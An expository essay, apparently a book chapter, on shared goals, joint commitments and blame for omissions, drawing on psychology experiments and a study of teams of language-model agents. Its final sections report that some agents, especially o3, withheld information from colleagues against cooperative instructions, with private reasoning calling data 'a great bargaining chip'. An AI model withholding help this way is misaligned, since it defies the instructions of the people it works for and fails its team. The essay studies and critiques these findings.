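Partners who have agreed on a goal and a plan may still abandon them because each thinks the other has. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers in a convoy. A is to lead until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that he doesn't know where B lives. Nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. Likewise, if B recognises the road, he can pull over to enjoy the view without telling A.

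The convoy can break up even if neither driver discovers anything of the kind. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may even be afraid to stop in case A misunderstands. Both drivers are considerate and willing to continue, but their individual intentions are not enough to keep them together.

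Levesque and colleagues therefore define a *joint persistent goal*. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. They have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, if:

1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both want p to become true;
3. they go on mutually believing that each has p as a *weak goal*, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true or that q no longer holds.

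An agent has p as a weak goal in any of three situations:

- The agent does not believe that p is true yet and wants it to become true.
- The agent believes that p is true and wants both partners to mutually believe this.
- The agent believes that p will never be true and wants both partners to mutually believe this.

Suppose A discovers that he can't lead B home. He no longer aims to do so, and they no longer have a joint persistent goal. But the third condition still binds him until the two mutually believe that the goal is impossible, so he has to let B know. The same applies if either discovers that they have already achieved the goal. If A privately concludes that the trip is now pointless because the reason for it has gone, he has to bring B to see this too before he is released.

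Under the definition, partners also may not omit their parts merely because they suspect that the other will. If A makes a strange turn, B has to continue until he knows that they have reached the goal or cannot reach it. B could waste time following a driver who is lost, but Levesque and colleagues reply that he can rely on A to tell him if so, whereas the convoy would break up if both gave up at the first doubt.

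In *On Being Responsible*, Jennings applies the idea to software that restores power after a fault in an electricity network. One agent drafts a repair plan, a second simulates it to see whether it would overload other parts of the network, and the first then revises it. If a user gives the simulator a more urgent task and it drops the joint task without telling the planner, the planner waits indefinitely.

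Jennings thinks that agents acting together need to commit to a common plan as well as share a goal. An agent may stop following the plan if it believes that the plan won't work, that somebody cannot carry out a step or has failed to, or that they have already reached the goal. It may also stop if it believes that another agent is no longer committed, which again allows one partner to stop because the other will. But an agent that stops must try to tell the others that it has stopped and why, so a partner who is still committed can correct the mistaken belief.

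Failing to tell a partner one is ready is therefore a separate omission from not doing one's part, and it may be a cause of the failure even if the other omission is not. Suppose Whiff and Poof can talk to each other, and each would push if he knew the other was ready, but both keep quiet and neither pushes. If Whiff had pushed without a word, they would have got 0. If he had said he was ready, both would have pushed. As with the cables, we hold Poof's willingness fixed and let his conduct change in response. On that version of the but-for test, Whiff's silence was a cause of their missing the best result, and so was Poof's. If Poof had been unwilling to push whatever he heard, Whiff's silence would not have been a cause, because speaking up would not have helped.

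The remedy requires reliable communication. Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach mutual belief, but a message may get lost. If A signals that he is turning back, he needs to know that B saw the signal, B needs to know that A knows, and so on. In practice, people stop checking early, and a wave from B's window is usually enough.

A joint persistent goal requires trust. If one partner suspects that the other doesn't share the goal, they have no joint persistent goal, even if the other thinks they do. In December 1956, Lucy told Charlie Brown that she was ready to hold the ball, then pulled it away. After enough broken promises, he has little reason to believe her, and even an honest offer may not persuade him to take part.

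## Which omissions count

Charlie Brown would have kicked the ball in December 1956 if Lucy had held it, or if the Queen of England had been visiting and had held it instead. The usual example is a plant that dies because a neighbour forgot a promise to water it. The plant would have lived if either the neighbour or the Queen had watered it, so both omissions pass the but-for test. This is the problem of too many omissions.

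Since an omission requires ability, we can leave out the Queen if she could not have got there in time. That still leaves everyone who could have, including Linus and any other child who was free that afternoon. To exclude more people, we need a list of who was supposed to do what before we apply the test. There are at least three ways to draw up this list, and a good way to check each is to see how it treats Linus, who could have held the ball but had no part.

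### A task, a commitment or an expectation

The simplest list contains the tasks that an agreed plan assigns. Alechina and colleagues' models of team plans follow this approach, including an agent's intention to do a task only if the plan assigns that task to the agent. Linus has no task, so his standing by cannot be a cause of the failure in these models.

This list suits a road crew but works poorly for strangers. *Marbles in Inaction*, by Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, gives the example of Billy, who sees a crashed car on a lonely road with an unconscious driver inside. He drives on, and the driver dies for lack of medical attention. No plan gave Billy a task, yet most people would say it mattered that he didn't stop.

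The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's notion of a *joint commitment* suggests a second list. According to the summary in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2019), partners who have committed themselves jointly owe it to each other to carry on until both agree to stop. An abandoned partner is therefore entitled to complain. Charlie Brown is entitled to complain about Lucy but not about Linus, who never committed himself to anything.

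The entitlement can also lapse. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, includes an example. In 2012, Bobby McDonald tied with a rival for a seat on the council of Walton, Kentucky, with 669 votes each. His wife Katie had not voted. She had offered to run to the polling station ten minutes before it closed, but he told her that one vote wouldn't matter. Her omission passes the but-for test, assuming she would have voted for him. But if she owed him her vote, he had released her from that obligation, and he told a newspaper that he didn't blame her.

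Joint commitment doesn't cover everyone who has a part. Alice and Bob, the workers with the two buttons, had duties to the chemical plant whether or not they had promised each other anything. *The Sense of Commitment* describes a strict philosophical view on which a commitment requires a person to express willingness to somebody who acknowledges it, and both to know that this has happened. Many people who work together never do this. We could also count partners who merely rely on each other, but then we have to decide how much reliance is enough.

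Schwenkenbecher, in *Collective inaction*, gives a third list, which does not require an agreement. She separates what people fail to do from the many things they merely don't do, such as walking a tightrope in Moscow. (She uses "omissions" only for deliberate cases and calls unintended ones "inactions". We use "omission" for both.) A person fails to do something if he could have done it and either he had sufficient reason to do it or others reasonably expected him to. The expectation may come from morality or from custom, such as the custom of saying hello. She doesn't count predictions based only on what someone usually does.

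A *sufficient reason* is one that no stronger reason outweighs. Schwenkenbecher chooses this standard because the alternatives seem too loose or too strict. There is some reason to do almost anything, even throw a typewriter out of the window, so almost any omission would count if any reason were enough. If an overriding reason were required, people would count as failing to act only when they ought to have acted.

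But her standard is still loose enough to include Linus. If he has nothing better to do, he has sufficient reason to hold the ball. He still has sufficient reason if he has an equally good reason to read his book, so whichever he chooses, he fails to do the other. Reasonable expectation alone gives a better result. People expect a passing driver to stop for an unconscious man, but nobody expects Linus to take over every job that Lucy neglects.

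| What puts an omission on the list | Lucy | Linus | Billy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned task** | yes | no | no |
| **Joint commitment** | yes | no | no |
| **Sufficient reason** | yes | yes, if he has nothing better to do | yes |
| **Reasonable expectation** | yes | no | yes |

It is therefore natural to start with partners' tasks and commitments when deciding which of their omissions count. In an emergency, an outsider's omission can also count if the outsider could reasonably be expected to help. A commitment also determines who may complain. If Lucy promises Charlie Brown that she will hold the ball and then lets it go, Linus may think badly of her, but only Charlie Brown can complain that she broke her word to him.

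### Failing together when only one person omits

Schwenkenbecher writes mainly about groups. A group fails collectively if its members did not do something that they could have done together and that needs at least two people, and if each member had sufficient reason to contribute or others reasonably expected them to. In her example, Hannah sings her part of a duet at the family's Christmas dinner, but it never occurs to her sister Mona to join in. Schwenkenbecher holds that the sisters *together* failed to sing the duet, although Hannah did not fail to sing her part.

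She admits that this sounds odd at first, since Hannah did make her contribution. But a duet takes both sisters, so neither can fail at it alone. By contrast, two neighbours who each leave a hedge untrimmed fail separately.

In the logic of bringing about, we would write ¬E_G p for the sisters, where p means that somebody sings the duet. But that formula is also true of the Queen and any stranger who did not sing one. Schwenkenbecher tests her extra conditions on herself, Queen Elizabeth II and a Fijian rugby player, who are not dancing together online. They could dance together, and there is always some reason to dance. But they have no particular reason to dance with *each other*, and nobody expects them to, so they have not failed at anything.

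The claim has larger consequences for vaccination. About 95 per cent of a population must be vaccinated against measles to protect people who cannot have the vaccine. Cases in Europe rose by 400 per cent in 2017 after vaccination rates fell. On Schwenkenbecher's account, the affected populations collectively failed to provide this protection, even though most of their members were vaccinated. Those who refused the vaccine did so deliberately, but typically without aiming to weaken other people's protection.

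Schwenkenbecher insists that saying a group failed is different from blaming its members. Hannah belongs to a pair that failed, but she may have nothing to apologise for. Collective inaction shows that there is a failure to explain, but we still need one of the lists to find the member who left her part undone.

### Imagining that somebody had acted

Experiments suggest that people judge a partner's failure by cause, effort and duty, and that the weight of each depends on the task. The experiments on cause start from a difficulty that the but-for test hides, which is that we have to decide which action would have replaced the omission. If Billy had stopped, he might have given competent first aid or panicked. When we remove an action instead, it is usually clear what remains.

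Stephan and colleagues studied this with animated marbles. Ball B rolls towards a gate and either goes through or misses, while ball A lies still. The researchers asked some of their 476 participants how strongly they agreed that B went through, or missed, *because* A did not hit it. Others estimated the chance that a collision would have changed the outcome. One group of participants had no particular expectations, a second had watched four clips in which A hit B, and a third had read that A belonged to a player who wanted to help or hinder B's owner.

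People called the omission more of a cause when B went through the gate than when it missed. The gate was small, so nearly any collision would have knocked a well-aimed ball off course, while few would have sent a badly aimed one through. Ratings were also higher when participants knew what A usually did or what its owner wanted, because they could then imagine a well-aimed shot instead of a random one. The average ratings correlated closely with the predictions of a computer model that simulates such collisions (r = 0.97).

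A second experiment, with 65 participants, removed the uncertainty by replacing ball A with a wall that could stand in only two places, so everyone knew what would have happened if the wall had moved. The average ratings were about 88 out of 100 when the ball went through and 89 when it missed.

Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, extended the work with three experiments and again found that the surer people are that the missing action would have changed the outcome, the more they regard the omission as a cause. Expectations matter because they affect which alternatives people imagine.

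Duty seems to play only an indirect role here, because ratings also rose after people watched a ball, which has no duties, behave in a certain way four times. The experiments don't explain why people pick out Billy and not the Queen, because each scene contained only one object that failed to move. Stephan and colleagues, following earlier work by Willemsen, suggest that people select Billy because they expected him to help.

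People also tend to judge actions to be more causal than inactions. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) again explains this by the alternatives that people consider. Lucy may therefore look more like the cause of Charlie Brown's fall when she snatches the ball away than when she forgets to hold it.

### How much depended on the partner

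Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, proposed that people combine two things when they judge a member of a team. One is *pivotality*, how close the person came to making a difference, which they measure in the same way as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The other is *criticality*, how much success seemed to depend on the person beforehand. If x means that the person does his or her part and y means that the team succeeds, then

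criticality = [P(y | x) − P(y | not x)] / P(y | x)

If success needs both partners, the team has no chance if either one fails, so each has a criticality of 1. If either partner is enough and each has an even chance of succeeding, the team is certain to succeed when a given partner succeeds and has a 1/2 chance when that partner fails, so each has a criticality of 1/2.

In an experiment reported by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, participants read about game-show teams whose members each had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams won if at least one player succeeded, some only if all did, and some under a mixture of these rules. After seeing the results, participants rated how responsible player A was for the team's win or loss. A weighted combination of pivotality and criticality explained 81 per cent of the variation across 36 judgements. When one factor was the same, responsibility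 ratings always rose with the other.

One comparison involved a double omission, in which both members of a two-person team failed. If either could have won the game alone, A's pivotality is 1 and A's criticality is 1/2. If both had to succeed, A's pivotality is 1/2 and A's criticality is 1. Participants held A *more* responsible when both had to succeed, although A's success alone would not have won the game. The model, which gave the two factors fixed weights, predicted a slight difference in the opposite direction. So people may be less willing to excuse Alice and Bob than the but-for test would suggest, though failing at a clicking game is different from reading a magazine during an emergency.

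Criticality can also differ between Lucy and Linus, whose degrees of responsibility were both 1 when neither held the ball. If they act independently, and Lucy holds the ball with probability l and Linus with probability h, then Lucy's criticality is 1 − h and Linus's is 1 − l. Charlie Brown's chance of kicking a steady ball cancels out of the formula. If Lucy is 90 per cent likely to hold the ball and Linus only 5 per cent likely, her criticality is 0.95 and his is 0.1.

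That fits the common view that Lucy let Charlie Brown down. But after twenty-odd years of the trick, l might be 0.02, which makes Linus's criticality 0.98. Her unreliability has made him more important to the kick than she is, even though he still has no role in it. Lagnado and Gerstenberg make a similar point about parents, who have a duty to look after their children even if we know they are incompetent and expect them to fail. Criticality therefore measures how much we needed somebody, which may differ from what we were entitled to ask of them.

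### Actual and possible effort

Many joint failures involve partners who did something but not enough. Xiang, Landy and others studied such failures in 2023, in four experiments with 717 participants. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues describe the design in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*. Two contestants try to lift a box. Each has a strength between 1 and 10, and effort is the proportion of that strength the contestant uses. A contestant's force is strength times effort, and the box goes up if the two forces add up to at least its weight.

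In one example, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. Contestant A uses 20 per cent of it and B uses 60 per cent. Their forces are 1 and 3, so the box stays down. The model that best matches people's judgements gives each contestant a blame score in three steps:

1. *Actual effort.* A held back 0.8 of the possible effort, and B held back 0.4.
2. *Possible effort.* Suppose A had tried harder by a random amount while B's effort stayed the same. A would have needed an effort of at least 40 per cent, which gives about a 0.76 chance of lifting the box. B would have needed at least 80 per cent, which gives a chance of about 0.53. Each contestant's score is the average of his or her own chance and 1 minus the partner's, so A gets about 0.62 and B about 0.38.
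3. *Combination.* The average of the first two scores is about 0.71 for A and 0.39 for B.

The correlation between this model and people's judgements was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. When two contestants tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, even if one was stronger and produced more force. When two contestants produced the same force, people blamed the stronger one more, who had tried less hard.

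So people consider more than how much each partner contributed. They also treat trying as a matter of degree, which the operator A_i cannot express. Step 2 also implies that a person is less to blame if their partner could easily have saved the lift. Degrees of responsibility work differently, because Lucy's stays at 1 even when Linus is standing within reach of the ball.

The participants saw each contestant's strength and effort as exact numbers, an advantage that partners rarely have. When people try to move a real piano, an observer sees only that it isn't moving and perhaps some sign of effort, such as a red face.

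Praise follows a slightly different rule. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues used the same kind of task to study how people give bonuses, with 360 participants in the first two experiments. Actual effort alone best predicted the bonuses.

Language models have judged these contests differently from people. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave 55 of them to three OpenAI models, which mostly assigned blame and credit by how much force each contestant exerted, and so blamed a weak contestant more than a strong one who had tried equally hard. *Actual or counterfactual?*, a study by the same team, tested ten models and found that most did the same. The models differed from people mainly when the lift had failed. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models. But anyone who asks a model which partner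 is to blame for a failure should check whether it is blaming someone for being weak rather than for not trying.

### Defecting, not knowing how and breaking the machine

Children distinguish between kinds of failure early. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, had 72 pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game together. BOLD's *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness* describes the game as "feeding the elephant" with marbles. The experimenters then arranged for it to break down in one of three ways:

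- The partner deliberately stopped playing her part. The other child protested, often by saying that this was not how one played, and later told on her.
- The partner did not know how to play. The other child tended to teach her.
- The apparatus broke. The other child blamed the apparatus.

The game stopped each time, so the children were not reacting only to the loss of the marble. The experiment shows that they recognised excuses. An ignorant partner still has a part but does not yet know how to do it, and the children responded by teaching her. Because the agreement was the same each time, the experiment does not show what difference an agreement makes.

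Other experiments varied whether the partners had an agreement. Kachel and colleagues' later study describes one by Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017), in which three- and five-year-olds protested when a partner broke a promise but not when the partner had made none. Vasil and Tomasello (2022) report that three-year-olds protest more after an explicit joint commitment than when they and a partner merely depend on each other.

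In the later study itself, Kachel and colleagues tested whether partners can dissolve a commitment. A child and a puppet agreed to collect beads from a machine that needed two players, and then the puppet left. It asked permission, gave notice or simply walked out. With 24 children of each age in each condition, the proportions who protested were:

| How the puppet left | Three-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
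|---|---|---|
| **Walked out** | 83% | 42% |
| **Gave notice** | 38% | 17% |
| **Asked permission** | 8% | 8% |

The child lost the same help in every condition, so the differences must come from how the puppet left. That supports Gilbert's view that partners can end a commitment by agreement. On that view, giving notice alone should not be enough, but it cut protests by more than half.

The advantage of asking permission over giving notice is less certain. Kachel and colleagues left out six children who refused permission, two aged three and four aged five. This was reasonable, since those children had not agreed to end the game. But if we count their refusals as protests, the last row becomes about 15 and 21 per cent, and five-year-olds no longer protest less than they did after notice, though the contrast with walking out remains. Only two protests used words like "must" or "should", so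 many children may have been objecting to the loss of help without claiming a right to it.

Later researchers have mostly asked new questions rather than repeat the 2018 experiment. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve earlier experiments on children's commitments, and only the 2018 one compares deliberate with unintended failures. In the paper's own study, 60 three-year-olds collected stickers with a puppet, which then wanted to leave either to play elsewhere or to help an injured friend. The children did not react differently to the two motives. However, they had made no spoken agreement with the puppet, and in another study the paper cites, children of the same age judged a broken promise less harshly when the motive was good. Three-year-olds thus seem to accept inability as an excuse more readily than a competing duty.

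Adults also consider what a partner meant to do. In three experiments by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), one agent helped or hindered another, sometimes only by signalling its intentions. A model that combined those intentions with the difference the agent had made matched people's judgements best. The third experiment examined how much responsibility people assign to the agent who was helped or hindered, depending on what that agent had learned from an earlier encounter. People may have less sympathy for an agent who keeps trusting a partner that has repeatedly hindered it.

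### Do norms decide what causes what?

One could object that none of this should affect what *caused* the failure. Suppose two neighbours both had a key and neither watered the plant, but only one had promised to. The plant died for lack of water. If the promise makes her omission the cause, then releasing her from it by telephone would change what killed the plant without changing what happened to it. The account would also be circular, because we wanted to find the cause in order to determine who was responsible, but we would first have to know who was supposed to act.

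The best answer is to separate the question of what caused the plant's death from the question of who has to explain it. Both neighbours' omissions pass the but-for test, so both are causes. The promise determines which neighbour has to explain herself. On this view, it is true that the plant died partly because the second neighbour did not water it, but saying so would usually be misleading. Norms guide our choice among the causes but never determine what counts as a cause.

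Psychologists have evidence that norms affect people's thinking more deeply than that. According to Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, whose argument Lagnado and Gerstenberg summarise, norms influence which alternatives come to mind. An abnormal event makes us think of how things normally go, but a normal event rarely makes us imagine an abnormal one. These norms include norms of proper functioning, so a machine part can violate one without being morally at fault. The influence of norms may explain why people call the forgetful neighbour *the* cause, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

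What we call the cause also depends on which norm we use. Lucy nearly always pulls the ball away, so her behaviour is normal by a statistical norm and Charlie Brown's trust in her is unusual. We would then have to say that he fell because he ran up. If the norm is instead that people should keep their promises, he fell because she moved the ball. An investigator who doesn't state the norm can get either answer.

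Even a but-for test without moral terms needs some information about people's parts. Whether Charlie Brown would have kicked the ball if Lucy had held it depends on how we imagine her holding it. In November 1952 she did hold it, but so tightly that he tripped. Her part was to hold it steady and let it go when he kicked it, so that is the action we have to imagine. Whether he would then have kicked it still depends on the ball and his foot. With Linus we have to make up an action, so we can be less sure that it would have worked.

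Distinguishing cause from duty also helps when partners quarrel. Even if the two neighbours never agree on who promised to water the plant, they can agree that one jug of water from either would have saved it.

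## Measuring missing help and missing effort

When a joint action fails, we usually see only the result and have to guess how hard the partners tried and how much they helped each other. Experimenters can rule out either too little trying or too little help, then measure how much of the failure remains. Psychologists have done this with people who pulled ropes or shouted together, and AI researchers have done something similar with teams of language models. It is less clear whether they measured the same missing help and missing trying that we derived in the logic of agency.

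### Pulling and shouting in groups

The oldest figures come from Ringelmann, who measured how hard people pulled on a rope. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg and eight people with 248 kg. Groups of three therefore reached 85 per cent of what their members could have pulled separately, and groups of eight only 49 per cent.

Psychologists long knew this study only from a short German summary of 1927. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) still called Ringelmann a German psychologist who never published it. Kravitz and Martin (1986) explain in *Ringelmann rediscovered* that he was a French agricultural engineer who collected his data in the 1880s and published them in 1913. He mainly wanted to compare ways of pushing and pulling loads. He attributed the drop in individual output in groups to poor coordination, though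 he knew that motivation could also play a part.

Ringelmann's figures can't show whether his groups fell short because their members pulled at different moments or because they pulled less hard, since either would reduce the group's total. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, found a way to separate the two. They first repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six male students. Then they had 36 other students each pull with five accomplices, who only pretended to pull. Each student wore a blindfold and stood at the front, while the accomplice behind him made the rope sway a little. Since only the student was pulling, any drop in his performance had to come from reduced effort rather than poor timing.

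Latane and colleagues did the same with shouting. Their 36 students, in groups of six, wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't hear themselves or each other. In some trials, they actually shouted in pairs or sixes. In others, one student was told he would be shouting with one or five others, while the rest of the group were told he would be shouting alone.

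The table gives the output per person as a percentage of what people produced alone.

| | Two people | Three people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rope, real group** | 91 | 82 | 78 |
| **Rope, believed group** | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| **Shouting, real group** | 66 | – | 36 |
| **Shouting, believed group** | 82 | – | 74 |

Students who thought five others were pulling with them lost 14 per cent of their pull, and real groups of six lost 22 per cent. Subtracting the first loss from the second leaves 8 points for poor coordination. For pairs, the same subtraction gives minus 1, which would mean that poor coordination made them stronger. The two rope experiments used different students and slightly different procedures, and Ingham and colleagues warn against comparing them strictly.

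Latane and colleagues also point out that a student who pulled alone knew five idle people were watching, while one who believed he was pulling in a group of six had no audience. The audience may have made students pull harder, rather than the group making them pull less hard. The results of the shouting experiment are safer to compare because the audience stayed the same size and the same people shouted in every condition.

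Real groups of six lost 64 per cent of their potential sound. People who only believed they were in a group of six lost 26 per cent through reduced effort, which leaves 38 points for poor coordination. For pairs, reduced effort accounts for 18 points and poor coordination for 16. Latané and colleagues conclude that each accounts for about half of the loss.

But this split depends on the order in which we subtract the two losses. Real groups of six produced 36 per cent of their potential sound where the students' reduced effort would have allowed 74, so poor coordination lost about half of the sound. If they had all shouted at full strength and lost the same proportion, they would have reached 49 per cent. Poor coordination alone would then have accounted for 51 points of the loss, and reduced effort for only the remaining 13. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes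 19 points to effort and 45 to coordination. The measurements give no reason to prefer any of these splits.

### Why poor coordination is not missing help

When several people pull a rope, they may pull in slightly different directions or reach their full strength at different moments. When they shout, their voices may point in different directions, peak at different times or partly cancel out as sound waves. None of this means that anybody withheld help. An omission requires the ability to do what was omitted, and the students with headphones couldn't have synchronised their shouts any better, so their imperfect timing wasn't an omission.

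The logical definition of help does not make this distinction. Suppose six people all try to shout together six times as loudly as one person, and fall short. It follows that none of them ensured success if the others tried, just as with the three people whose piano was too heavy for them. We would then have to record six missing help conditions, although the group failed only because of how sound behaves.

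In these tasks, reduced effort is itself missing help. A person on a rope can help the others only by pulling, so someone who pulls less hard both tries less and helps less. The experiments can therefore distinguish reduced effort from poor coordination, but not from reduced help.

The students who shouted less loudly still shouted at 74 per cent of their individual strength, and may not have noticed the difference, so it would also be too simple to say that they omitted to try. Latane and colleagues suggest several explanations. The students may have expected the others to slack off and seen no reason to work hard for shirkers, which resembles the cases in which each partner omits to act because the other will omit to act too. Or they may have thought that nobody could tell how loudly any one of them was shouting. If the members of a group of *n* share the reward equally, each gets back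 only 1/*n* of what his own effort adds. The students may also have saved their strength for the trials in which they had to shout alone. Later theories, which FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* summarises, likewise predict that people will try less hard if they expect no recognition or think their contribution is redundant.

### Ten agents with information to share

To measure missing help separately from missing effort, we need a setting in which helping others and working on one's own part are different acts. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed one for AI agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of the same language model play colleagues in a firm. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always has two tasks to complete. Each task requires four pieces, and other agents usually hold most of them.

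A run lasts 20 rounds. Every agent gets a turn each round, in which it can ask for pieces of information, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who has what. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. The agent that submits a task earns $10,000 and those that supplied the information earn nothing, but the instructions tell all agents to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no reason to share or to refuse, while an agent that followed its instructions would always share.

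To find out how much a perfect team could achieve, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task at once. Each task takes two rounds, because agents ask in one round and submit in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, because the pieces gradually spread among the agents and they had to ask for fewer.

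Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 161 tasks on average, or 78.9 per cent of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, fewer than the smaller and generally less capable o3-mini, which completed 103. The correlation between performance and a popular rating of general ability was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but o3's result shows that a generally capable model can cooperate poorly.

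### Automating one side of the exchange

Two further conditions were meant to show why the teams fell short. In one, the program requests all missing pieces for the agents, who decide whether to answer. Yadav and colleagues attribute any remaining shortfall to withheld, late or altered information, which they call a failure of cooperation. In the other, the program truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. A shortfall in this condition is a failure of competence. The table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of the ceiling.

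| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

Teams of o3 agents did almost perfectly when answers were guaranteed, so they were evidently able to ask and submit. Their results did not change when the program made the right requests for them. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents answered well when the program made the requests, but guaranteed answers did not help them, because they asked or submitted badly.

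This comes closer to the logical breakdown than the rope does. An agent that answers a request helps a colleague, and one that asks and submits is trying to complete its own task. But "competence" covers more than trying, because an agent may do its best and still ask the wrong colleague or submit a task in the wrong format. The measure therefore combines missing effort with inability, and we have to separate the two when we look for omissions.

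The results also describe ten copies of a model together, so they show how the model tends to behave as a teammate but not which agent failed the team in a particular run.

### Why the two shortfalls do not add up

These measurements do not divide a team's total shortfall into a part due to missing help and a part due to missing competence, because the shortfalls in the two automated conditions do not add up to the total. For o3, they are 85 and 5 points, which add up to 90, while the total is 83. For o3-mini, they add up to 91 points, while the total is 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they add up to 12 points, while the total is 21.

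We could instead count how many points each kind of automation adds. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, automating requests adds 20 points and automating answers adds 10. Together these exceed the 21 points that were missing because either repair recovers some of the same lost tasks, much as either Lucy or Linus could have held the ball. For GPT-4.1-mini, automating requests adds 24 points and automating answers adds 9, but 94 were missing. As in a double omission, one repair achieves little by itself. The remaining 61 points appear only when the program does everything, including submitting.

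The but-for test holds everyone else's conduct fixed, but agents in an experiment can react to a change. The study's appendix shows that automating the requests sometimes changed how agents answered and submitted.

When requests were automated, o3's teams submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they had all the information, compared with all of them when answers were automated. Automating requests therefore did not isolate willingness to help, because the agents also failed to submit tasks that were ready. They submitted 31 tasks per run in that condition, so about 73 were ready. Submitting all 73 would have brought them to only 36 per cent of the ceiling, or perhaps somewhat more, since each submitted task makes room for a new one. Missing or late answers are therefore probably still the larger part of o3's problem.

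Some independent evidence supports this. Each agent wrote private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases occurred in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for.

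Some of this may not be rivalry. Another o3 agent planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept the information after sending it. The instructions told agents how to "transfer" information, so the agent may have mistakenly believed that it would lose whatever it sent. If so, we should judge it more like the child who did not know how to play the marble game than like the one who deliberately stopped. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's written thoughts may be a rationalisation of its choice rather than the cause.

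### The puzzling case of o3-mini

Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini among the models that fail mainly because they don't cooperate. Yet when o3-mini agents made their own requests, the number of truthful answers was 94.6 per cent of the number of requests. That figure includes information that agents sent without being asked, so the share of requests that got an answer may have been lower. When the program made the requests instead, output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent of the ceiling, which is strange because the team had less work to do.

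The appendix shows that the response rate fell to 76.5 per cent and the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted fell from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent. These figures are hardly low enough to explain the result. If every request has a 76.5 per cent chance of success, all four pieces for a task arrive in the first round about a third of the time. Since the program repeats its requests every round, about 80 per cent of tasks should be ready after two rounds. Output could be much lower if the same requests repeatedly went unanswered, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

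o3-mini's private thoughts don't suggest deliberate withholding either. Only 0.1 per cent of them contained explicit phrases about withholding or leverage, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 completed tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the private thoughts confirm deliberate choices in the models they class as uncooperative, which is plausible for o3 but not for o3-mini.

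The automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents, but a test with 20 agents instead of ten seems to offer little support for this. The reported efficiency of o3-mini at submitting ready tasks fell from 95.4 per cent with ten agents to 46.8 per cent with 20, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The teams of 20 completed 187 tasks, which is 46.8 per cent of the 400 that 20 agents could be expected to complete, and the other models' figures for 20 agents follow the same formula. By that formula, the teams of ten score 51.4 per cent, so doubling the number of agents made little difference.

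With some models, an agent may also keep better track of its tasks when it has to ask for the information itself. This can't be true of all models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when the program did the asking. The drop in o3-mini's output remains unexplained, and it is too early to say that its agents were unwilling to help.

### Three remedies

If the diagnosis is right, different remedies should help different models. Yadav and colleagues tried three:

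- *Explicit instructions.* The agents read that they should request all the information they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as they can.
- *A bonus for sharing.* The sender earns $1,000 for every piece it truthfully shares, a tenth of what a task is worth.
- *Less visibility.* The agents no longer see each other's revenue, public system messages or their own earlier thoughts.

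The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of completed tasks, in per cent.

| | Explicit instructions | Bonus | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | +83 | +191 | +22 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | +99 | +75 | +49 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | +78 | +47 | +26 |
| **o3-mini** | +25 | +20 | +29 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | +64 | +20 | +114 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +21 | +10 | +4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +6 | −5 | −15 |
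| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +2 | +1 | +1 |

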